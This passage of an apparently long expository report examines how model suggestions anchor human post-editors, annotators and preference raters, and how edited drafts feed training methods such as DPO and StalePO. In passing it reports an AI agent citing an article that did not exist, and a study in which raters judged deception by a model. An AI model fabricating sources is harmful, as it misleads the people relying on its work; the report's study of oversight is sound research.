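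In a larger experiment, reported in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) told 15 professional post-editors that the Czech draft they were editing might come from a person or a machine. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the human translation scored 0.90 and the machine drafts averaged about 0.75. Editors generally made fewer changes to drafts from better systems, as one would expect if the amount of editing depends on the draft's quality.

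Editing also depended on the task. Zouhar and colleagues gave the raw output of one of their best systems to a second group, the reviewers, who were told to fix only true errors and knew that someone might already have edited the text. The reviewers' versions scored 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the post-editors' versions of the same output. Either the stricter instructions or the knowledge that the text might already have been edited could explain the difference.

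The experiments on missed errors avoid this objection by starting with a list of errors known to be in the draft. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, annotators examined 24 drafts that both translators and language-processing specialists had edited. The translators, who had a far lower edit rate, left 131 errors unchanged and the specialists 68, out of roughly 350 in each case. So the translators edited less partly because they missed errors. The study suggests that they may have lacked the technical knowledge to see them, whereas many of the specialists were correcting translations of their own papers. There were only four translators, so this is weak evidence about translators in general.

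In the same annotations, DeepL produced the best raw translations, but the best edited texts started as drafts from another system, Systran. This is a reason not to judge a draft by its own quality alone.

### Fewer errors left, and a smaller share caught

Better drafts can lead to better final texts even when checking gets worse. In an invented example, an older system makes 10 errors in a document and the post-editor catches half of them, leaving 5. A newer system makes only 4 errors, but they are harder to see and the post-editor catches 30% of them on average, leaving 2.8. Even without any checking, the newer system's draft would have fewer errors than the older system's corrected one.

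Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft, but their final texts still contained fewer errors than those from 2014.

The two GPT-5 drafts were closer in quality, and which one led to better final texts depends on which errors are counted. The plain draft had 31 errors, and students left 49.2% of them untouched, so about 15 of the machine's errors remained in the final text. The idiomatic draft had 24 errors, but students left 70.8% untouched, so 17 remained. They would have had to tackle at least 37% of the idiomatic draft's errors to do as well as the other group, and they tackled 29%. But people also add errors and botch corrections, and the students who changed less did this less often. Counting these faults too, the final texts had about 27 each when students started from the plain draft and about 22 when they started from the idiomatic one.

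### Checking fluent model outputs

Feedback workers who check a chatbot's answers probably have a harder task than post-editors. Clumsy phrases used to show post-editors where to look, but current models write few of them. The students in Geneva could open the source text with one click and still left it closed for most of a minute. A worker who checks medical advice may have no source text and have to search for something to compare the answer with. A preference comparison may help when the two answers contradict each other, but not when both contain the same mistake.

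Even errors that are easy to see can get through. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports that journalists, including professionals, filmed AI-written scripts without removing phrases that the AI had plainly made up. Subtlety can't fully explain why those phrases stayed in.

Part of the reason may be that checking finds errors less often as the machine improves. If one answer in ten contains an error and each takes five minutes to check, even a perfect checker spends 50 minutes for every error found. If one in a hundred does, that rises to more than eight hours. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that motivating careful inspection therefore becomes more expensive as AI gets better. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea on 181 professional recruiters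 who reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations of varying quality. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its preferred candidate automatically, and they judged the applications more accurately than recruiters with the better AI.

This doesn't mean companies should give people worse drafts. Choosing a candidate is a single decision that a recruiter can make without help, but a worse translation or answer has more errors to remove. Yamada's students ended up with better texts when they edited the better system's output.

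Telling people to trust machines less may not help much either. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, had 11 professional translators post-edit legal contracts, and those who trusted machine translation more tended to produce better texts. This is only a correlation among a few people, and perhaps being good at post-editing had led them to trust machine translation more. But it suggests that someone can think well of a system and still check its work. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. But the editors who thought the highlights had not influenced them give reason to doubt that people can notice such effects in their own work.

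Seeing an error firsthand may do more than a warning to make people check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when they had confidence in the AI. One of them started verifying again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Planting errors could provide such reminders, and would also measure how many errors people miss.

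How much this matters depends on what the checking is for. A client who receives a text with 2.8 errors instead of 5 has little reason to complain. A developer who uses the corrections to learn where a model goes wrong sees 5 faults in 10 with the older system and about 1 in 4 with the newer one. The developer receives the other faults in text that a person has read and approved.

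## Anchoring in annotation: when raters start from a model's suggestion

Anchoring is easier to measure in annotation than in translation, because labels and scores are simpler to compare than sentences. Researchers can give some raters a pre-filled suggestion and others none, then count how often each group gives the model's answer.

### Labelling conversations

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers normally kept a label if at least three had chosen it.

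Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw the labels GPT-4 proposed for it, shown as a line of suggested tags, as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. The table shows what share of GPT-4's proposed labels the workers also chose.

| Workers who chose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
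| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity. The five workers unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when they saw them highlighted, compared with 8% when they did not see them.

The researchers then used the workers' labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that matched the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. Suppose GPT-4 gives "Mistrust or Skepticism" to 10 excerpts and the workers give it to 8, with 6 excerpts in common. Then 60% of GPT-4's labels matched the key, it found 75% of the key's labels, and its F1 is 0.67. Across all 20 labels, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the key from unaided workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's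 labels were the same both times, so the score was higher because its suggestions had influenced the second key.

Meta's Llama model gained about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers saw its suggestions. The two models' labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either model's labels matched unaided people's. A developer who used one model to check labels influenced by the other might therefore find few errors.

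The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the conversations. Unaided workers found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, and workers who saw GPT-4's tags found it in 19. A health department using the second set of labels would conclude that data played a much larger part in people's vaccination decisions than the first set would suggest.

None of this proves that the suggestions made the labels worse. The excerpts had no official correct labels, unaided workers often disagreed, and a person choosing among 20 labels can overlook one that fits. But on average the workers rated the suggestions only a little better than "somewhat" helpful and accurate, even though the majority accepted them more than four times out of five.

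The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They did no better on questions that tested their understanding, but those questions were so easy that only people paying little attention would have failed them.

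### Checking error marks

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested suggestions on a task with firmer answers. They hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to judge English-to-German translations. A program based on GPT-4 had already marked the error spans it found. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and then scored each segment from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with those from the same task without pre-filled marks.

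The program tended to mark too much rather than too little. Zouhar and colleagues preferred this because people can delete a false mark faster than they can search a whole text for a missed error.

To check whether translators relied on the marks, the researchers corrupted some of the translations without marking the errors they added. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each translator saw both the intact and corrupted versions of these segments, in random order.

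| | Without pre-filled marks | With pre-filled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted words marked as an error | 56% | 71% |
| Intact version scored higher than corrupted one | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, intact version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score, corrupted version | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Average score, all segments | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |

Translators overlooked fewer of the corrupted words when they started from the program's marks, which suggests they weren't trusting the program to find the errors. Having marks to adjust may have made them read more closely, much as the highlights in *QE4PE* may have made editors more alert. But the corrupted words were obvious nonsense, so the result is only weakly reassuring about subtle errors. Surprisingly, translators without marks left 44% of the corrupted words unmarked.

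The scores were less encouraging. Translators with pre-filled marks scored the intact version higher in 76% of pairs, compared with 86% for translators without them. On average, corrupted versions scored the same either way, but intact versions scored almost four points lower when the program had marked errors in them. The drop from 86% to 76% seems to be because the marks made good translations look worse, which brought their scores closer to those of the corrupted versions.

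The translators showed no sign of growing more reliant on the program. They deleted, kept and added marks at about the same rate at the end of the task as at the beginning. They also reacted to its mistakes, accepting 84% of its marks in the document before a corrupted one and 73% in the document after it. A steady rate can't rule out that some translators relied on the program from the start. In 88% of the segments where the program had marked nothing, the translators added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the program missed little, but it could also have happened because translators skimmed the unmarked segments.

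Time per segment fell modestly, from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per error span fell by more than half, from 71 to 31 seconds, but largely because the program had supplied most of the spans.

### Explaining the different results

The translators moved towards the machine's answer too. The program marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the translators who started from its marks ended with 1.63, more than three times as many as translators who worked without them. One difference between the experiments is that Zouhar and colleagues had planted errors that the program left unmarked, so they could see whether people noticed them. Schroeder and colleagues could not make the equivalent check because they had no list of labels that GPT-4 had wrongly omitted.

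The tasks also differ in how obvious an error is. The squirrels are clearly wrong, but two careful people can disagree about whether a remark shows mistrust. When several labels are defensible, a worker has little reason to reject the suggested one.

Even when a task has correct answers, though, people can miss errors in the suggestions they start from. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had written them and included several kinds of error. Participants dealt correctly with 82% of figures that contained a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. All the errors could be checked, but participants caught only 31% of those that required them to understand and apply the rules on which emissions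 count.

Professional skill probably helps, and Schroeder and colleagues note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence. But experts can be anchored as well. In Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, four policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each worked on one transcript alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the suggestions. One expert's agreement went from 0.60 to 0.62 and another's from 0.29 to 0.84, so the effect may vary a great deal between people, although the transcripts differed too. Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts became much faster, reading 225 words a minute instead of 96. (The speeds leave out one expert whom interruptions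 had slowed down.)

The four experts had earlier drawn up the list of topics in two pairs. One pair worked without suggestions and agreed on 27 topics. The other started from 22 that GPT-4 had proposed, mostly merged or removed items, and finished with 12. When all four combined their work, they kept five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance, which some of them defended firmly. Two people per group is too few to conclude much from the counts, but the result resembles priming in translation because the experts who edited GPT-4's list rarely thought of what was missing from it.

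The program's tendency to mark too much may also have helped the translators, because most of its mistakes were false marks, which are visible on the screen. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals delete such marks. The researchers added false marks, labelled as major errors, to existing annotations of news translations, on words that three earlier annotators had all considered fine. Translators reviewing the marks kept 13% of the false ones unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%, while the typical translator kept roughly one in ten. If some false marks also survived in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, they would help explain the lower scores.

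Whether a program marks too many errors depends on who is checking it. Riley and colleagues used two systems, one a version of the program in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment. When working from scratch, their translators, who regularly mark errors, marked 2.7 times as many as the systems did. When they reviewed the systems' marks, they added about two new ones for each existing mark. People used to finding many errors may treat a machine's list as a starting point, while others treat it as nearly complete.

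### When agreement stops being evidence of quality

Companies and researchers often judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree. This makes sense when raters work separately, because they seldom make the same mistake, but it makes much less sense when they have all seen the same suggestion, which can lead them to the same error.

Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Any two of them will agree on 68% of the questions, and the majority of the five will be right on 94%. Now suppose that a model, also right 80% of the time, suggests an answer to each question and all five people accept it. They will agree on every question, but the majority will be right on only 80%. Agreement, the usual measure of label quality, will have risen even though more of the labels are wrong.

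Even unaided people share some mistakes, because certain questions are hard for nearly everyone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking facts without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with between five and six ratings per sentence. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Showing people the same suggestion gives them more mistakes in common. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors were more systematic and less random when annotators started from a machine's labels than when they worked alone.

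Higher agreement is hard to interpret, as it was among the translators who judged German translations. When the researchers calculated scores from the error marks, the correlation between two translators' scores was 0.33 without pre-filled marks and 0.67 with them. Zouhar and colleagues attribute that increase to the pre-filling itself. They are more hopeful about the rise from 0.38 to 0.53 in the correlation between scores that translators chose directly, because the program did not suggest those scores. But the translators chose them after looking at the same pre-filled marks, so these scores were not independent either.

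Better evidence comes from comparisons with people who did not see the same suggestions. Translators who started with pre-filled marks gave scores that matched an earlier evaluation by a separate group of experts more closely than translators who started without them did. Riley and colleagues similarly compared marks that translators made by editing a machine's suggestions with marks that other translators made by editing human suggestions. The machine's suggestions improved agreement in nearly every comparison. The suggestions therefore probably improved the annotations in both experiments.

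Even so, a suggestion can favour one of the systems under evaluation. Zouhar and colleagues gave translators error marks from a program that ran on GPT-4. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both according to the program and according to the translators who used its marks. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

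For some judgments, agreement isn't the goal. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them normal or abnormal. With a machine's suggestions, they worked 23% faster and agreed more. Little is lost when a suggestion settles a disagreement of a few seconds about when an event begins. But whether someone's behaviour is abnormal can depend on the viewer's experience and values, and a developer may want to record disagreement about that. In this small pilot, the variety of labels changed only slightly overall, so the suggestions seem to have affected mainly the timing.

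Where correct answers exist, researchers can look at the cases the model gets wrong, since those are where a person has something to add. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people answered questions from eight sets of tasks, such as spotting deception by a model or an unsafe plan. One form of help offered up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short explanation. The majority of three raters was right on 62.5% of questions without help and 61.7% with the candidates. But on the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on those it got right it rose by 7.3 points. A second form of help, in which a model split each question into parts and usually filled in most of them, gave similar results. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause, but anchoring would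 produce this pattern, which isn't visible in the overall accuracy.

### Anchors in preference comparisons

Preference comparisons normally have no pre-filled answer, but other features of the task, such as the order of the responses, may still influence the choice. There is little evidence that order affects human raters. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on feedback data in Chinese, people showed no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o tended to favour the later response. Developers can also shuffle the order so that a preference for the first response cancels out over many comparisons.

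Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of research in which people had no settled opinion and formed one on the spot, influenced by wording, order and context. They expect this problem to be smaller when one response is plainly better, and larger when workers judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that any particular feature swayed those annotators, or that the remaining ones were right. But people without a settled view are presumably easier to sway, which is a reason to keep checking for anchoring.

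The evidence on length is more consistent. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several other datasets with the same tendency. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suspects a similar preference for length in its English data, because a model trained on that data wrote longer responses. In *Cheems*, people preferred the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

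Length is closer to a shortcut than to an anchor in the strict sense, because it doesn't give the worker a first answer to adjust. The shortcut is often reasonable, since a longer response may cover more of the question. The reversal in *Cheems* suggests that people notice when a response is too long. The bias is small in a single comparison and matters mainly because training can magnify it.

Tone has a weaker effect in the same research. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found slightly more joy and love in the chosen responses and slightly more anger in the rejected ones. This finding concerns warmth, and leaves open whether a confident tone wins over workers who can't check the facts. The opinion a worker starts with may have a stronger influence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people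 preferred.

An AI-written critique that points out the flaws in each response is the closest thing to a true anchor. If it makes clear which response is better, it works much like a pre-filled choice, but it also gives the rater an argument for that choice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

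Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested a similar combination. Their raters checked the accuracy of single sentences written by the company's Gemini model, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main results concern 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low. Raters who saw its verdict, reasoning and evidence judged about 85% of sentences correctly when the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Other raters saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither misled nor helped them. Choosing between two responses is a different task from checking a sentence, so the effect on preference comparisons could be larger or smaller.

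### Testing remedies

Two inexpensive remedies have had little effect. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the tags came from AI, and they accepted the tags about as readily as workers who weren't told. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but accuracy didn't improve. A larger bonus might have helped, though participants may already have been trying their best.

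Offering alternatives did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues showed raters the candidate answers in random order and hid which one the model favoured. When the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in tasks about deception and 16% in tasks about values. Choosing at random among the three candidates would have done better. The raters could not see the model's ranking, so the wrong answer must usually have looked more convincing.

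Letting raters reject a suggestion without correcting it may get more errors reported, but also more false alarms. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was barely lower.

Who does the checking may matter more. Around 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. This conflicts with the finding from the 11 legal translators, where more trust in machine translation went with better texts. The larger study deserves more weight, but a general dislike of AI is different from low trust in a familiar tool. Neither study shows that making people more sceptical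 would make them more accurate.

Seeing a machine fail may make people less likely to accept its suggestions only for a short time. The translators accepted fewer marks just after the program had missed an obvious error. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the next seven much as other participants did. Some of them may not have noticed the early errors, which were less obvious than the one about squirrels.

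Showing raters evidence without a verdict has had better results. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where its hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. No other form of help improved accuracy when the verdict was right without reducing it when the verdict was wrong. But when the researchers repeated the test after raters from the same pool had become more practised, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made raters less accurate than they were alone.

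The most direct remedy is to have people judge before they see the suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a related experiment in which people estimated unknown quantities and saw an anchor either before or after the background information. If the anchor was 20 and the true value was 120, the average results correspond to an estimate of 71 when the anchor came first and 88 when it came after the information. The later anchor had less influence, even though participants had only read the information by then and had not committed to an answer.

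Committing to an answer first doesn't entirely remove the influence of a model's suggestion. The pathology experts recorded their own estimates before seeing an AI's, and still gave the AI's nearly as much weight as their own. They may have forgotten their first answers during the two-week break, so a suggestion shown seconds after a person answers could have less effect. It could also have more if people treat it as the correct answer.

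Some teams avoid the question by not asking the same person to decide again. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labelled sentences by what they revealed about the speaker, such as age or gender, before anyone considered a model's labels. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where annotator and model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this design because of Schroeder's and Choi's findings, but did not test it against another.

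Judging before seeing the suggestion takes more work, because the worker has to do the whole task unaided. A developer could limit the extra work by asking for unaided judgments on only a random sample of items. Comparing these with judgments made after seeing a suggestion would show how much the suggestions change people's answers. The developer could also use the unaided judgments to measure agreement between raters without the machine's influence.

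## Corrections as training data: what an anchored edit teaches a model

A worker who edits a model's output gives the developer two texts, the draft and the edited version. If the worker missed an error or kept the machine's wording, both texts contain it. Whether the model learns that error or wording depends on how the developer trains on the two texts.

### From an edit to a preference

Developers usually train on the edited text and discard the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that this wastes information. Someone who changes a translation presumably thinks the new version is better, so each edit also records a preference for the edited text over the draft. The editor creates the preferred text, so nobody has to ask them to choose between two finished texts, as in an ordinary comparison.

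Choosing between two translations can be hard. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 14 people compare 400 pairs of German-to-English translations, while 16 others rated the same 800 translations from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.24 for the comparisons and 0.23 for the ratings. Agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28 when the researchers adjusted for how strict each person was, which they could not do for the comparisons. Berger and colleagues cite this study as showing that comparisons are less reliable than ratings, but the figures support only a weak version of that claim.

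The ratings had a clearer advantage in training. A reward model trained on them tracked translation quality better than one trained on the comparisons (rank correlation 0.22 versus 0.13). A translation system trained with the ratings-based reward model improved slightly more (1.1 versus 0.8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation). People found it hardest to compare translations that were similar or equally bad. A draft and its edited version are often very similar, but the editor has already indicated which is better.

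However, edits take much longer than simpler feedback. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten people, most of them translation students, correct some German drafts of TED talks and only mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Training on either kind of feedback raised a translation system's BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on a fifth of the corrections, roughly as many as people could make in the time the markings took, raised it only to 24.1, so markings improved the system more for the same amount of work.

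The participants also agreed more about how much of a sentence to correct (0.54) than about how much to mark (0.20). But they seem to have corrected too readily. They left 26% of the drafts unmarked when asked to mark, but only 0.3% unchanged when asked to correct. They also missed real errors. One draft turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the wrong name. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, because the machine's mistake passes into the person's text while the person fixes more obvious problems. An edit is good evidence that the new text is better overall, but weaker evidence about any particular word.

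### The direct preference optimization loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues removed that step in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, trains the main model directly on pairs of responses by minimising a quantity called the loss. For an edited text E and a draft D, the loss is:

```
loss = −log σ( β log[π(E|x) / πref(E|x)] − β log[π(D|x) / πref(D|x)] )
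```

- x is the prompt, which for a translation includes the source text.
- π(E|x) is the probability that the model now in training gives to the edited text, and π(D|x) is the same for the draft.
- πref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began. The ratio π/πref is above 1 if training has made a text more likely and below 1 if it has made it less likely.
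- β is a positive number that the developer chooses, often about 0.1. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ is the function that reward models use, 1/(1 + e^−z), with z as the difference between the two terms. The closer the result is to 1, the smaller the loss.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so σ gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited text and halves that of the draft, the difference between the logarithms, multiplied by a β of 0.1, is 0.14. σ then gives 53% and the loss falls to 0.63.

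The loss would be the same if the edited text became four times as likely and the draft stayed where it was, or if both became less likely and the draft's probability fell by a factor four times as large. DPO controls only the gap between the two. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that this can make a model worse, because training may make the preferred text more likely even when it is poorer than what the model would write by itself.

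### A draft with two errors

Suppose a lease says the tenant must return all keys within ten days. The machine's draft reads, "The tenant can return all keys within ten weeks." The worker changes "weeks" to "days" but misses "can", so the edited version reads, "The tenant can return all keys within ten days."

A language model gives each word a probability that depends on the prompt and the words before it. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the argument is the same.) The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. If the model gives "can" a probability of 0.6 after "The tenant", then log 0.6 appears in the sums for both the edited version and the draft. DPO subtracts one sum from the other, so "can" cancels out, as does every other word before the first edit. The difference between "days" and "weeks" remains, so DPO makes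 "days" more likely relative to "weeks" without directly penalising or rewarding "can".

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. Its loss is the sum of −log probability over every word in the edited text, and it doesn't take the draft into account. Training therefore makes "can" more likely in the same way as "days", and the model learns an error that remained in the text after a person corrected it.

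If the worker leaves the draft untouched and the developer treats this as approval, for instance by using the draft as an example to imitate, the model learns both errors.

| Word | Fine-tuning on the edited text | DPO on the edited text and draft | Untouched draft recorded as approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can" (wrong, missed) | More likely | No direct effect | More likely |
| "weeks" (wrong) | Not in the text | Less likely relative to "days" | More likely |
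| "days" (right) | More likely | More likely relative to "weeks" | Not in the text |

With DPO, an untouched draft would teach the model nothing, because the draft and the final version would be identical and the difference between the probabilities the model assigns them would always be zero.

The training effects of a missed error don't cancel exactly if the error comes after the first edit. If the worker had corrected "can" to "must" and missed "weeks", then "weeks" would follow "must return all keys within ten" in the edited version and "can return all keys within ten" in the original. DPO would make "weeks" more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. These effects should largely offset because the contexts are so similar, but the model still gets a small push towards writing "weeks" after the corrected wording, which is the wording the developer wants it to use.

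Training on error marks can also treat unmarked words as correct. In the best version of their 2020 experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues gave every marked word a weight of −0.5 and every unmarked word a weight of +0.5, so the system learned to repeat any error that nobody marked. Since even professionals miss many errors, and some pay schemes reward them for changing little, an untouched passage is poor evidence that someone checked it and found it correct.

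### Training translation models on edits

Berger and colleagues tested these methods on existing collections of drafts and post-edited translations. They had 7,000 examples from Wikipedia for English to German and 9,290 from Microsoft's software texts for English to Russian. Post-editors had left 6% of the German drafts and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged.

The researchers trained Tower, a multilingual language model, in five ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the edited texts. The second was preference training, using a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between edited text and draft rather than an ever larger one. The third combined the two losses. The last two started with fine-tuning, then added either preference training or the combined loss. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric, on sentences outside the training data.

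| | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the data | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Post-edited versions in the data | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Tower before this training | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited texts | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Preference training | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| Combined loss | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then combined loss | 95.9 | 95.9 |

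Fine-tuning before preference training worked best overall because preference training only changes how likely two texts are relative to each other. If the model would hardly ever write either text, it can learn to rank them correctly and still write something else. Fine-tuning makes the model likely to write the edited texts, and preference training then makes them more likely relative to the drafts.

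Fine-tuning on edits before preference training mattered most for Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. It added little for German, which Tower could already translate well. Preference training alone did about as well on a second metric when that metric scored German translations without a reference. A model that is already competent may therefore gain less from fine-tuning on edits first.

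Fine-tuning also made the drafts more likely, although the model wasn't trained on them, presumably because they were so similar to the edited texts. Before training, Tower gave the edited version a higher average probability per word than the draft in 58% of the German test pairs. This rose to 62% with fine-tuning alone and to between 68% and 70% with preference training. In Russian, fine-tuning alone lowered the figure from 59% to 57%. That difference could be due to chance, but more than half of the Russian "edits" were identical to the drafts, so fine-tuning on them largely trained the model to reproduce machine output.

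All of these scores come from automatic metrics, and the researchers used one of them to decide when to stop training. Nobody checked whether human readers preferred the results. The measured probabilities are stronger evidence, because they show directly that training on both texts separates the two texts' probabilities more than training on the edited text alone.

### Old edits and newer models

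Berger and colleagues trained on edits that were better than the drafts, and for Russian much better than what their model could write. Companies often have only edits of older systems' drafts, because they replace their translation systems faster than they can afford to collect new edits. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied this problem at Amazon. They wanted to improve a newer model using old post-edits of translations from English into Hindi and Turkish. The newer model's translations were already better than the old edits in most respects, but the edits were still better in a few, such as following the company's style guide.

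The researchers first compared the edited Hindi text with the old drafts and with the newer model's translations. The average edit rate was 0.43 measured from the old draft and 0.52 measured from the newer translation. In 55% of 24,220 segments, the edited text was closer to the old draft, and in 24% it was closer to the newer translation. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that post-editors correct rather than retranslate. That is probably right, but nobody translated these segments without a draft, and some translators might have chosen wording closer to the older system's anyway.

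They then trained the newer model in several ways and measured the share of Hindi segments that passed all seven quality checks. Fine-tuning on the old edits raised that share by 1.8 percentage points. DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the usual variation between runs.

Their own method, StalePO, makes both the edited text and the draft less likely, but the draft more so. The model can then learn what the editor objected to without learning to imitate the rest of the edited text. Two further terms limit the damage. One applies a penalty if the model's own original translation becomes less likely, and the other limits how far its word-by-word predictions can drift. (The paper calls the first of these an anchor, which has nothing to do with anchoring in people.)

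StalePO raised the pass rate by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. None of its three components had much effect alone. An AI judge did most of the checking, but professional translators who evaluated 2,000 Hindi segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points. However, the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators. Amazon doesn't disclose the absolute pass rates, so it is hard to say how serious that loss is. Dhaipule and colleagues warn against using the method when the edits are better than the model's own output, since the model should then imitate them.

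The old edits were also misleading as reference translations. When the researchers scored models against them, the fine-tuned model's BLEU score rose from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO scored lowest, at 36.4. For instance, the style guide called for the English word "enter" to be spelled out in Hindi script, but the edits used a formal Hindi word, so a model that followed the guide lost points. GPT-4 similarly benefited when researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

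### Edited responses in general-purpose models

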